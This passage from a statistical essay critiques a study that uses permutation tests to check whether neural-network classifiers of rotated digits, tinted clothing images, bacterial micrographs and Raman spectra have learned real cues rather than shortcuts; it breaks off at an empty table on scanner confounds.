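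The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 99% probability that the classifier has found the cue, and the voice classifier's p-value of 0.58 does not mean there is a 58% chance that it had learned nothing about Parkinson's disease. Suppose researchers test 100 classifiers, of which 10 have found a cue, and the test detects 8 of those 10. At a threshold of 0.05, a valid test will also give a significant result by chance for about 4.5 of the other 90, so more than a third of the significant results will be false positives.

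A lower p-value does not mean that the classifier is more accurate. As the number of people in the voice data rose from 22 to 240, the AUC fell but moved towards the upper tail of the null distribution, which suggests that the classifier was beginning to detect the disease. Even then, none of the 30 splits gave a p-value below 0.05.

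## Checking the test on images with a planted cue

Nobody knows beforehand whether images of patients or bacteria contain the cue, so nobody can check that a p-value is right. Wadduwage and colleagues therefore planted cues of known strength in images of handwritten digits and clothing, and ran the test at each strength. If the test works, the p-value should be large without a cue and fall as the cue gets stronger.

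They used two small networks. One is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image to pick out strokes and edges, and has about 390,000 adjustable weights. The other is a vision transformer, which cuts each image into 49 square patches and learns how to combine them, and has about 680,000 weights. Every run made five passes through the training images.

### Rotated digits

In the first experiment, the classes are again the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and the cue is rotation. Wadduwage and colleagues set the mean rotation to a chosen angle between 0 and 90 degrees for 0 to 4 and to zero for 5 to 9. For each digit, they drew one angle at random around its class mean, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and rotated all images of that digit by it.

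After nearly every relabelling, both classes mix rotated and upright digits, so rotation alone no longer separates them.

The table gives the convolutional network's results at selected angles. The last column comes from five replications of the whole experiment.

| Rotation | Accuracy | p-value | p-value over five replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98.51% | 0.908 | 0.856 |
| 5° | 98.88% | 0.728 | 0.360 |
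| 10° | 99.70% | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| 15° | 99.73% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 30° | 99.82% | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 45° | 99.88% | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 90° | 99.86% | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Between 0 and 10 degrees, accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points, which is a drop from about 149 errors to 30 on MNIST's 10,000 test images. Both networks would seem excellent judged by accuracy alone, but the p-value fell from 0.908 to 0.008.

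The value 0.008 recurs because the true labelling usually ties with its mirror image. This value also means that none of the 50 near-copies reached 99.70%, so the network did not learn both the rotation and two exceptions in five passes.

The replications show that 10 degrees is close to the limit of what the test can detect here. At least one of the five p-values at that angle must have been well above 0.05, because their standard deviation was 0.092. The random angles may explain why the p-values at 5 degrees were so unstable. If both sets of angles had a standard deviation of 2 degrees, then in about four draws out of ten at least one "rotated" digit would be turned less than one of the upright ones. At 10 degrees this would happen in fewer than one draw in a hundred.

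### Why the p-value is so high without rotation

Without a cue, the p-value stayed high (0.856, with a standard deviation of 0.11) across five replications that all used the same two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. This division therefore seems to be harder to learn than most. If the researchers had drawn the classes at random, a p-value near 0.9 would not be unusual, since every value would be about equally likely.

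The likely cause is that this labelling separates digits that look alike. *Multi-Subspace Neural Network for Image Recognition* (2020) reports that its network had the most trouble with 2 and 7, 3 and 5, and 4 and 9. In *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025), a network with 98.54% accuracy on the ten digits mistook 4 for 9 and 9 for 4. Confusing two digits doesn't cause an error if both are in the same class. Splitting the digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 separates all three pairs, which only 48 of the 252 labellings do.

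The result at 10 degrees is more convincing because the true labelling started near the bottom of the ranking and the rotation moved it to the top.

### Tinted clothing

The second experiment adds a red tint to FashionMNIST pictures. Wadduwage and colleagues copied each grey picture into the red, green and blue channels of a colour image, then multiplied each channel by a random number. The numbers for green and blue averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03. For the untinted class (footwear, bags and shirts), red followed the same distribution. For the tinted class (the other clothes), the average for red ranged from 0.50, which is no tint, to 0.85. They drew new numbers for every picture, so a weak tint is visible in only some pictures of a class.

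| Average red multiplier | Convolutional: accuracy | Convolutional: p-value | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no tint) | 93.66% | 0.412 | 92.28% | 0.244 |
| 0.55 | 94.92% | 0.156 | 94.31% | 0.084 |
| 0.60 | 97.52% | 0.024 | 97.43% | 0.012 |
| 0.65 | 99.16% | 0.012 | 99.02% | 0.008 |
| 0.70 | 99.80% | 0.008 | 99.75% | 0.012 |
| 0.85 | 100.0% | 0.004 | 100.0% | 0.008 |

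Both networks' p-values fell from high to low as the tint grew stronger, crossing the 0.05 threshold at a tint strength of 0.60. Even at 100% accuracy, where ties could have raised the p-value, at most one relabelling matched the accuracy obtained with the true labels.

Without a tint, the p-values of 0.412 and 0.244 suggest that this division of the clothing is roughly average in difficulty. The shirts probably reduce accuracy the most. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a network trained on the ten types mistook 104 shirts for T-shirts, 52 for pullovers and 38 for coats. All 194 of these mistakes would put a shirt in the wrong class here, which helps to explain why accuracy without a tint is about 93% rather than 98%.

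The result at 0.60 also shows that a network can use the cue and the clothing type together. If the red multiplier has a standard deviation of 0.03 in the tinted class too, the two distributions overlap, and a classifier that measured the multiplier perfectly but ignored everything else would be right about 95% of the time. The convolutional network reached 97.52%, which is more than it achieved without the tint and more than colour alone could give it, although the p-value was only 0.024.

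Colour is an easy cue for neural networks. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network on simple shapes whose colour, form, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well. They then tested the networks on shapes whose features predicted different labels. A vision transformer and a plain feedforward network relied almost entirely on colour. A convolutional network also used colour most, and orientation least. A network with about 1,200 weights could learn to sort the shapes by colour, but even one with 273,000 could not fully learn to sort them by orientation. Orientation may be easier to learn from the digits, since they have a usual upright position and many of the shapes do not. Still, the ranking fits the results of Wadduwage and colleagues, whose two networks both detected the tint, while only the convolutional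 one reliably detected a moderate rotation.

### The transformer and the rotated digits

The transformer's p-values on rotated digits followed no clear pattern. Wadduwage and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a much smaller transformer, whose results are in the last two columns. The researchers report no replications for the smaller model.

| Rotation | Accuracy | p-value | Accuracy over five replications (± standard deviation) | p-value over five replications | Smaller transformer: accuracy | Smaller transformer: p-value |
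|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 95.59% | 0.536 | 94.7 ± 1.6% | 0.624 | 82.19% | 0.588 |
| 10° | 96.89% | 0.236 | 87.1 ± 9.6% | 0.768 | 87.76% | 0.176 |
| 20° | 95.75% | 0.604 | 94.0 ± 3.2% | 0.684 | 89.60% | 0.052 |
| 30° | 98.49% | 0.004 | 95.0 ± 2.2% | 0.644 | 91.98% | 0.016 |
| 45° | 97.23% | 0.336 | 95.1 ± 1.9% | 0.700 | 93.22% | 0.012 |
| 60° | 96.17% | 0.088 | 97.5 ± 1.1% | 0.252 | 93.15% | 0.016 |
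| 90° | 98.84% | 0.012 | 99.1 ± 0.2% | 0.008 | 93.36% | 0.004 |

The first run gave a p-value of 0.004 at 30 degrees, the lowest possible, and 0.336 at 45 degrees, where the cue is stronger. The replications gave 0.644 at 30 degrees and 0.700 at 45, so a researcher who had done only the first 30-degree run would have reported a clear detection that usually does not recur. The transformer detected the rotation every time only at 90 degrees.

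Wadduwage and colleagues first suggest that 45 degrees may be a special case, citing two earlier studies with unusually low accuracy at that angle. But in both studies, *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders* (2015) and *Unified Deep Supervised Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (2017), networks had to recognise digits at an angle missing from the training images, and the second study started from only 1,000 digits. The transformer here trained on digits rotated by the same angle as in the test. Even on the harder task, accuracy is not always low at 45 degrees. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) reports 99.1% with ordinary training at 45 degrees, compared with 95.6% at 0 and 96.7% at 75. The replications also suggest that 45 degrees is not a special case, because the p-value there was about as high as at 20 or 30.

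### Was the transformer too powerful?

Their main explanation is that the transformer had more capacity than the task needed, so nearly every labelling reached the same very high accuracy and the cue could not make a difference. They tested this with a smaller transformer. Its p-value fell from 0.588 to 0.004 with only one small reversal, and they regard the explanation as confirmed.

Although saturation can hide a cue, as it probably did in the autism study by Cavallo and colleagues, the transformer was not close to its accuracy ceiling. It misclassified 2% to 7% of the test images in most of the first runs, and more in many of the replications. The convolutional network was much closer to 100% at every angle, and its p-values were orderly. In the clothing experiment, both networks reached 100% and still gave small p-values.

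The transformer had probably not finished learning. In *Vision Conformer* (2023), a comparable transformer with the same patch size averaged 98.34% on the harder task of naming all ten digits, after 500 passes, or roughly 117,000 weight updates. The transformer in the rotation experiment made about 4,700 updates, each with a tenth of the initial learning rate, and reached about 95% on two classes.

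### Training noise as the rival explanation

A half-trained network's accuracy can vary widely from one run to the next. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on a standard set of small photographs, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 6.6 points. After 64 passes, the standard deviation was 0.15 points. With short training, runs that did well on one half of the test images also tended to do well on the other half, so some networks really were better than others.

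The standard deviation of the transformer's accuracy over the five replications was between 1.6 and 9.6 points at every angle up to 45 degrees, while the convolutional network's never exceeded 0.6. Each replication drew new rotation angles, but a change of a few degrees is unlikely to lower a well-trained network's accuracy by several points.

Noise of this size can easily hide the cue's effect. Suppose the rotation improves the transformer's result by 1.2 points, as a 10-degree rotation did for the convolutional network, and single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. If all labellings are otherwise equally hard, the true one will rank in the top 5% only about 15% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, it would rank there almost every time. Consistent with this, the p-value in the replications became reliably small only at 90 degrees, where the standard deviation had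 fallen to 0.2 points.

Wadduwage and colleagues fixed the random seed for training, but two labellings trained with the same seed still differ by chance. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, showed that changing a single weight early in training makes two otherwise identical runs diverge. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), the smallest possible change to one starting weight produced about as much variation as any other source of randomness. Relabelling changes the training labels of whole digits, which also alters the weights, from the first update onwards.

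If the rankings were pure chance, the p-values would average 0.5 and spread widely. At 15 degrees, they centred on 0.88 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so something besides noise must have lowered the true labelling's rank. The cause may have been the three pairs of similar digits, or a fixed seed that happened to work badly with this labelling.

### What else changed in the smaller transformer

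The smaller transformer has about 4,200 weights, less than 1% of the original number, but Wadduwage and colleagues also changed its design. They cut the image into 16 larger patches instead of 49, reduced six processing layers to one, and removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also removed the position embeddings, which encode each patch's location in the image.

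Without position embeddings, a vision transformer gives the same answer if we shuffle the patches, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out. The smaller network therefore had to classify each digit from 16 unordered patches, which makes the digits much harder to tell apart. Its accuracy without rotation was 82.19%, compared with 95.59% for the original network. But the patches still show which way the strokes run, and rotation changes that. The new design may therefore have weakened the shortcut while leaving the cue largely intact, which would produce an orderly fall in the p-value whether or not the original network was too powerful.

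The figures support this reading. Between 0 and 90 degrees, the smaller transformer gained 11 points of accuracy, while the convolutional network gained less than 1.5. An 11-point gain is large enough that the true labelling can reach the top of the ranking even if training is fairly noisy.

Training may also have been less noisy, because this network had a single layer and Kwok and colleagues found that shallower networks are more stable. But they also found that wider networks are more stable, and this one was much narrower than the original. Without replications, we can't tell how much its accuracy varied.

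### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most direct test is to train the original transformer for longer, say until its accuracy stops rising, with the true labels and with every relabelling. If noise caused the irregular p-values, they should then fall steadily as the angle grows. Longer training should make the irregularity worse if excess capacity caused it, because even more labellings would reach the accuracy ceiling.

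Another option is to keep the five passes, train several times with each labelling, and rank the labellings by their averages. In the example above, with a cue worth 1.2 points and a standard deviation of 2 points, about 17 runs per labelling would put the true one in the top 5% about 80% of the time. There are 126 distinct divisions of the digits, so each angle would need roughly 2,100 runs, which is practical for networks this small.

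To test the effect of position embeddings, we would remove them from the full-sized transformer and change nothing else. We would then shrink the network in steps, keeping the embeddings, to isolate the effect of size.

The existing data could settle part of the question. The transformer's accuracy must hardly vary between relabellings if the capacity explanation is right, and must vary by several points if the noise explanation is right. Wadduwage and colleagues trained the network on all the relabellings, so a histogram of its accuracies for each angle would show which explanation is right.

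### Why a high p-value does not show what the transformer used

Wadduwage and colleagues take the transformer's high p-values as a sign that it relied more on the digits' identity than on their rotation. The p-values don't support this interpretation, because the relabelled runs measure only what a network can learn without the cue. The transformer might have scored 97% by using rotation with the true labels, and 97% by recognising the digits in the relabelled runs. Noise could also produce a high p-value for a network that used both rotation and identity.

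The method of Scimeca and colleagues directly tests which cue the model follows. We would show the transformer trained with the true labels upright images of the digits 0 to 4 and rotated images of 5 to 9. If it assigns an upright 3 to the second class, it is following the rotation, whereas assigning it to the first class means it is following the shape. This needs no retraining, but it requires images in which the cue is paired with the opposite group. Such images are easy to make for rotated digits but usually impossible to obtain for patients.

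The researcher even chooses which feature to call the cue. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) divides MNIST into the same two classes and colours 90% of the first class red and 90% of the second green. In this dataset, colour is the shortcut and the digit is what the network should learn.

### Gaps in the reporting

Several of the published figures are inconsistent. For the convolutional network at 0 degrees, the p-value is 0.9685 in the text and 0.9080 in the table. Both are far from significant, so the conclusion is the same.

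The p-values in the main table are all multiples of 1/250, but ten digits can be labelled as two classes of five in 252 ways, and the researchers say that they ran all of them. They may have left out two labellings or rounded the divisor to 250. Either would change a p-value by less than 0.01. The figure of 0.9685 matches 123/127 rather than any multiple of 1/250 or 1/252. That fraction could come from counting the 126 distinct divisions and adding 1.

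The p-values over five replications are probably medians, although Wadduwage and colleagues describe them as means. For the digits, and for the convolutional network on clothing, every one is a multiple of 0.004, which is what medians would give but would be a remarkable coincidence for means of five such numbers. Several entries are also 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.004. These can't be means, because no value can be lower than 0.004, so a mean of 0.004 would require all five values to be the same and the standard deviation to be zero.

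The replications of the clothing experiment agree suspiciously well. Without a tint, the convolutional network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.01 points, or about one test image in 10,000. Jordan's networks had similar accuracy on a test set of the same size, but their standard deviation was 0.15 points even after 64 passes. The clothing replications may have shared their seeds and tints. If so, they largely repeated a single run and give little information about how stable the p-values are.

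## Applying the test to bacterial images and spectra

A laboratory usually needs two to four days to find which antibiotics will work against an infection, because it has to grow the bacteria first. A network that classifies single bacteria from a microscope image, or from the light they scatter, could give an answer much sooner. But the bacteria in such studies often come from very few isolates. Wadduwage and colleagues list 13 studies of bacteria and other cells that report accuracies near 100%, each using thousands to hundreds of thousands of measurements from far fewer specimens. They ran the permutation test on two public datasets of this kind, treating each isolate as a group.

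### Microscope images

The images come from *Highly sensitive quantitative phase microscopy and deep learning* (Ahmad, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2023), which Wadduwage co-wrote. Phase microscopy measures how much each part of a cell delays light, which depends on the cell's thickness and composition. The researchers imaged 21 isolates of five species and kept 472,795 pictures of single bacteria. Their networks separated resistant from susceptible bacteria with 96.4% accuracy and identified the species with 98.6% accuracy, after combining predictions for several dozen pictures.

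Another of their networks learned to recognise individual isolates. Given 127 pictures at a time, it identified 19 of the 21 isolates without error, so the group shortcut was available.

Wadduwage and colleagues tested three tasks on subsets of these isolates. Resistant bacteria survive antibiotics that kill susceptible ones or stop their growth. Gram type divides bacteria by their cell wall, which is 20 to 80 nanometres thick in Gram-positive bacteria and 1.5 to 10 nanometres thick in Gram-negative ones. *Acinetobacter baumannii* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* are species that often cause serious infections. The fourth column assumes that every isolate supplied the same number of images.

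| Task | Isolates per class | Possible labellings | Accuracy from always choosing the larger class | Observed accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant or susceptible | 5 and 5 | 252 | 50% | 72.00% | 0.312 |
| Gram-positive or Gram-negative | 3 and 7 | 120 | 70% | 76.09% | 0.340 |
| *A. baumannii* or *K. pneumoniae* | 4 and 5 | 126 | 56% | 77.04% | 0.048 |

These accuracies are lower than those from 2023, probably because they are for single pictures. If a network classifies 72% of an isolate's pictures correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 31 pictures is correct more than 99% of the time. But voting doesn't add isolates, so the higher accuracy is no stronger evidence that the network has learned a resistance cue.

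The 2026 paper does not state how the pictures were divided between training and testing. It follows the setup of Ahmad and colleagues, who split individual pictures into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The results also suggest that pictures of the same isolate appeared in both the training and test sets. Without pretraining, the resistance network scored 79.88%, and about six in ten labellings scored at least as high. If whole isolates had been held out for testing, relabelled runs would rarely have scored that high.

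### Judging the three microscopy results

For resistance, nearly a third of the labellings were at least as easy to learn as the true one, so the 72% is not evidence that resistance leaves a visible trace. Wadduwage and colleagues go slightly further and suggest that the model does not capture a strong or stable signal for resistance or Gram type. They may be right, but with only five isolates in each class, labellings that nearly match the true one can produce a large p-value even when the cue is clear.

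The Gram result has the same weakness. Swapping the labels of one Gram-positive and one Gram-negative isolate gives 21 labellings that nearly match the true one. If the network did as well on all of them as on the true labels, the p-value could not fall below 22/120, or 0.18. But a visible difference is plausible because the microscope can detect height differences of about 2 nanometres.

Plain accuracy is also a poor measure for this task. The network scored only 6 points more than it would by always answering "Gram-negative". If some isolates supplied many more pictures than others, the score from always choosing the larger class varies between relabellings, and this variation could determine where the true labelling ranks. Balanced accuracy would largely avoid this problem.

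The species result has a p-value of 0.048, which means that six of the 126 labellings, including the true one, reached the observed accuracy. If one more had reached it, the p-value would have been 0.056. Wadduwage and colleagues call the evidence weak because 0.048 is well above the smallest attainable p-value of 0.008.

Exactly five labellings group just one isolate with the wrong species. They give one class name to four of the five *K. pneumoniae* isolates, and the other name to the fifth and to all four *A. baumannii* isolates. A network that recognises the species needs to memorise only one exception to learn such a labelling. If these are the five that matched the true labelling's accuracy, the species cue may be strong, and the p-value is as high as 0.048 only because there are so few isolates. If the five that matched it instead mixed the two species thoroughly, the cue is weak.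 The paper does not give the accuracies of the individual labellings, which would settle this.

The cells' appearance may also reflect how the researchers prepared them. *K. pneumoniae* stuck readily to the silicon surface used for microscopy, after about 30 minutes. *A. baumannii* did not stick as readily, so Ahmad and colleagues used a more concentrated sample and left it for around an hour. Any visible effect of the longer soaking would distinguish the two species as reliably as their natural shapes do.

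### Resistance and species in the isolate list

The p-value for resistance assumes exchangeability, meaning that any five of the ten isolates were as likely to be the resistant ones. The isolates that Ahmad and colleagues list make this doubtful:

| Species | Gram type | Resistant isolates | Susceptible isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Acinetobacter* | negative | 5 | 1 |
| *Escherichia coli* | negative | 5 | 2 |
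| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | negative | 5 | 0 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | positive | 1 | 1 |
| *Bacillus subtilis* | positive | 0 | 1 |

The published list leaves out *B. subtilis*, which must be susceptible because the paper reports 16 resistant strains without it. That makes only five susceptible isolates, and the 2026 test must have used all of them. It also used all three Gram-positive isolates, so its five resistant isolates were an *S. aureus* and four Gram-negative isolates that the paper does not name.

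The choice of those four matters a great deal. If all four were *K. pneumoniae*, a network could classify nine of the ten isolates correctly by recognising species alone. If two were *E. coli* and two *Acinetobacter*, it could classify only six correctly that way. In the first case, relatedness among the isolates would tend to make the p-value too small.

Relatedness can also raise the p-value, because a labelling that separates similar items is hard to learn, as when digits are split into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The true labels put the two *S. aureus* isolates in different classes, although they were similar according to the network that identified isolates. The true labels may also separate similar *E. coli* isolates. When that network classified 63 pictures at a time, it misidentified the resistant isolate *E. coli* 102 as a susceptible one in just under 30% of cases.

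A better test would use all 21 isolates and permute labels only within species. The susceptible label could go to any one of the six *Acinetobacter* isolates, any two of the seven *E. coli* and either of the two *S. aureus*, while *K. pneumoniae* and *B. subtilis* would keep their labels. That gives 6 × 21 × 2 = 252 relabellings. Even then, the isolates within a species might not be fully comparable. The only susceptible *Acinetobacter* has no species name in the list, and one of the two susceptible *E. coli* is K-12, a standard laboratory strain.

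### Penicillin or meropenem

The second dataset contains Raman spectra instead of images. In Raman spectroscopy, researchers shine a laser on a sample and measure how the wavelength of the scattered light changes, which depends on the sample's chemical bonds. Each spectrum is a list of 1,000 intensities, usually from about one cell. The test works the same way, because a network can also recognise an isolate from its spectrum. Highmore, Hanrahan and colleagues used a version of Raman spectroscopy to tell apart 20 isolates of one species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, with 93% accuracy.

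Ho, Jean and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid identification of pathogenic bacteria using Raman spectroscopy and deep learning*, collected the spectra from 30 isolates of bacteria and yeasts, and took the test spectra from separately grown cultures of the same isolates. This prevents a network from relying on a quirk of one culture, but it is still a within-group split. The 2026 paper does not say whether it used the same split.

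Wadduwage and colleagues trained three networks on two tasks. The simple network has three hidden layers. The improved one also uses the slope and curvature of each spectrum, and RamanNet is a convolutional network designed for Raman data. MRSA is *S. aureus* that is resistant to the antibiotic methicillin, and MSSA is *S. aureus* that is susceptible to it.

| Network | Penicillin or meropenem: accuracy | p-value | MRSA or MSSA: accuracy | p-value |
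|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 75.00% | 0.105 | 80.20% | 0.8 |
| Improved | 77.80% | 0.001 | 73.80% | 1.0 |
| RamanNet | 80.14% | 0.015 | 70.40% | 0.9 |

In the first task, the label is the antibiotic that doctors normally choose for the species. RamanSPy's *Bacteria classification*, a worked example from a software library for Raman data, shows seven isolates in the penicillin group and eight in the meropenem group, which gives the 6,435 possible labellings.

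The two small p-values are good evidence that the networks found something that separates these groups. But the labels are based on species, not on how each isolate responded to either drug. Penicillin works mainly on Gram-positive bacteria such as streptococci, and meropenem is a common choice for Gram-negative gut bacteria, so the networks may have learned only Gram type. That would still help a doctor choose a first treatment, but it would not show that the networks can detect resistance.

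Wadduwage and colleagues attribute the simple network's p-value of 0.105 to a lack of expressive power, but poor training is at least as likely an explanation. They trained it for eight passes at a learning rate of 0.000005, a twentieth of the rate they used for the same network on MRSA. In the RamanSPy example, logistic regression assigned spectra to the dataset's eight treatment groups with 94.6% accuracy. All three networks were less accurate even though they had to distinguish only two of those groups, so they probably missed much of the information in the spectra.

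### Five isolates cannot rule out a signal

The MRSA task had only two resistant and three susceptible isolates, so the p-value could not be lower than 0.1, even if resistance had been plainly visible in every spectrum.

Wadduwage and colleagues state this limit above their results, yet conclude that the high p-values indicate "a consensus on the lack of a Raman signal" for resistance. The p-values do not justify that conclusion. The three networks' results are also not independent, because all three networks learned from the same five isolates and ten labellings. If a labelling is hard for one network to learn because it separates similar isolates, it is likely to be hard for the other two.

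The networks' accuracy is not evidence of a signal. The simple network scored 80.20%, and at least seven of the nine other labellings did as well or better. For the improved network, all nine did. Always answering "MSSA" would score 60% if each isolate supplied the same number of spectra.

Ho and colleagues had also tested their network on new isolates. It told MRSA from MSSA with 89.1% accuracy on the original five isolates. On ten isolates from patients, five of each kind, accuracy was 61.7%, or 65.4% after further training on some of the patients' isolates. Accuracy may have fallen because the network had learned to recognize the original isolates, or because it is difficult to learn what resistance looks like from only five examples. Ten isolates are also too few to show whether the network could tell new MRSA from MSSA better than chance, since coin tosses would get at least six of the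 ten right 38% of the time.

A much larger study makes it likely that there is a signal. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus and carbapenem-resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae from Raman spectra*, trained a network on 266 *S. aureus* isolates and tested it on the other 722. It identified MRSA with 88% accuracy and an AUC of 0.92. Recognising individual isolates could not have helped, because none of the test isolates were in the training set. The isolates came from two collections, with 58% MRSA in one and 48% in the other, but guessing from the collection alone would give only about 54% accuracy.

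Lin and colleagues mixed the bacteria with silver nanoparticles, which strengthen the Raman signal, so a measurement with a weaker signal might not detect what they found. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the device. Even so, their result is far better evidence about resistance than a test with five isolates.

Wadduwage and colleagues could have run a more informative test with the data they had. Adding the ten patient isolates to the original five would have given seven MRSA and eight MSSA isolates, which can be labelled in 6,435 ways instead of ten.

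### Trying several models or tasks

If there is no cue, the chance that at least one of three independent tests gives a p-value of 0.05 or less is up to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The *Bonferroni correction*, applied above to the hydrogen study, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, capping the result at 1. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

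| Test | Original p-value | After correction for three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopy: resistance | 0.312 | 0.936 |
| Microscopy: Gram type | 0.340 | 1 |
| Microscopy: species | 0.048 | 0.144 |
| Penicillin or meropenem: simple network | 0.105 | 0.315 |
| Penicillin or meropenem: improved network | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Penicillin or meropenem: RamanNet | 0.015 | 0.045 |

It is debatable whether the p-values from the three microscopy tasks need correcting for multiple testing, because each task addresses a different question. A researcher who had planned only the species test could report its p-value of 0.048 uncorrected, but one who ran all three tests and picked the one that succeeded should report the corrected value of 0.144.

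The case for correcting for multiple tests is stronger with the spectra, because success by any of the three networks would have led to the same conclusion. The improved network passes easily, and would still pass after correction for all nine tests on bacteria, with a p-value of 0.009. RamanNet's result is too close to the threshold to judge. Its p-value appears to come from a sample of about 1,000 relabellings, which gives the corrected value a standard error of about 0.012. Elsewhere in the paper, the same network has a p-value of 0.016.

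The correction covers only the tests that researchers report. Wadduwage and colleagues started with the simple network and tried the other two after it gave a high p-value. They argue that this lets their method distinguish an inadequate model from a missing signal, but they had no rule for telling the two apart. They attributed the failure to the model when one network failed on the antibiotic groups, and to the bacteria when three failed on MRSA. A researcher who always attributes failure to the model can keep trying new models until one gives a small p-value by chance.

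With few groups, there is little room to search over models. The smallest p-value in practice is 0.029 for four isolates against four, so a Bonferroni correction for just two models makes significance at the 0.05 level impossible. With five against five, this happens at seven models. Running every model on each relabelling and keeping the best score is usually less strict than Bonferroni because it allows for similarities between the models.

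### What a study should report

Readers need the number of groups in each class, because some classes can be very small even when the total is large. *Rapid culture-free diagnosis of clinical pathogens via integrated microfluidic-Raman micro-spectroscopy* (2025) describes a database of 342 isolates from 36 species, fewer than ten per species on average. *Rapid identification of porcine bacterial pathogens* (2026) is a good model because it lists the number of isolates for each kind of bacteria, assigns whole isolates to training (588) or testing (252), and gives the number of test isolates beside each score. Readers can therefore see that a perfect score for *Trueperella pyogenes* is based on five isolates. A classifier that is right only 55% of the time would get all five right about once in 20 attempts.

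Researchers working with bacteria should also name the groups, since the groups' species and ancestry affect whether the labels are exchangeable. They should state whether the same isolate appears in both the training and test sets and, if so, whether the test measurements come from a separate culture.

The smallest attainable p-value should be reported alongside the observed one. Wadduwage and colleagues report it, but they give two different values for the resistance task, 0.0040 and 0.0083. With 252 labellings, 0.0040 is correct by their formula.

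They published histograms of the relabelled accuracies for the digits but not for the bacteria. Awais and colleagues published them for their steel images, but gave p-values for only two of their six methods. A complete report would list every model in the order the researchers tried them, with each model's accuracy, p-value and training settings, and explain how they chose those settings.

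## What a small p-value leaves open, and which further tests to run

If a study has plenty of groups and the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.001, the classifier does better with the true labels than with nearly all the reassigned ones. This result is not enough to show that the classifier "has captured a true, generalizable relationship" between images and labels, although Wadduwage and colleagues interpret such results that way.

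Relabelling breaks every association with the true labels, including unwanted ones. If one machine scanned all the sick patients and another scanned all the healthy ones, accuracy may fall because the labels no longer match the disease, because they no longer match the machine, or for both reasons. The p-value can be equally small in each case. Even the planted rotation and tint would count as shortcuts in a real task.

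The word "generalizable" is also misleading, because a shortcut that works for new patients from the same study can still fail at a hospital where the diagnosis is unrelated to which machine took the image.

### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

The best-known cases of shortcut learning come from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that detect pneumonia also work at other hospitals, using 158,323 X-rays from three institutions (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). Networks trained at one hospital did well there but worse elsewhere, because they had learned features specific to that hospital.

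DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a similar weakness in COVID-19 detection networks, which relied on left-right markers, the direction of the X-ray beam, and image processing specific to an institution. A permutation test between patients cannot distinguish such features from signs of the disease.

Some of these shortcuts do not show up in the patient records. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can distinguish COVID-19 X-rays from the others, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical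 professionals.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists patient positioning and text annotations among the shortcuts that have kept models out of clinical use, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a shortcut in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, on 10,000 chest X-rays. An effusion was present in 4,975 of the 5,000 images of women and 25 of the 5,000 images of men. They tested the networks on X-rays in which sex and effusion were unrelated, and computed accuracy separately for men and women with and without an effusion. In the worst of these four groups, one network was right only 26% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment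 shows how strongly a network can rely on such an association, but it does not measure how often real datasets contain one.

### Ten patients and two machines

Suppose machine A scanned five sick patients and machine B scanned five healthy ones, and the images contain no sign of the disease. A network that can tell only the machines apart still classifies every patient correctly under the true labels. Of the 252 ways to label five patients sick and five healthy, only the true labelling and the one with every label swapped give all of a machine's patients the same label. The p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.008, which is the lowest value such a study can normally reach.

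Now suppose machine A scanned four sick patients and one healthy one, and machine B the reverse. The machine still predicts the diagnosis for eight of the ten patients. To allow for this, we can permute labels only among patients scanned by the same machine. There are five ways to choose the healthy patient on A and five ways to choose the sick patient on B, which gives 25 relabellings, including the true one.

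The network that recognises only the machine scores 80% on all 25 labellings, so its p-value is 1, apart from training noise. A network that detects the disease can score higher with the true labels than with the other 24 labellings, which gives a p-value of 1/25, or 0.04. Swapping the class names in the true labelling would produce a tie, but this set excludes the swapped version because it would leave machine A with one sick patient instead of four. Any other tie would raise the p-value to at least 2/25, or 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

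The table shows the p-value for a network that recognises only the machine.

| Sick and healthy patients on each machine | p-value, permuting freely | p-value, permuting within machines | Smallest p-value within machines |
|---|---|---|---|
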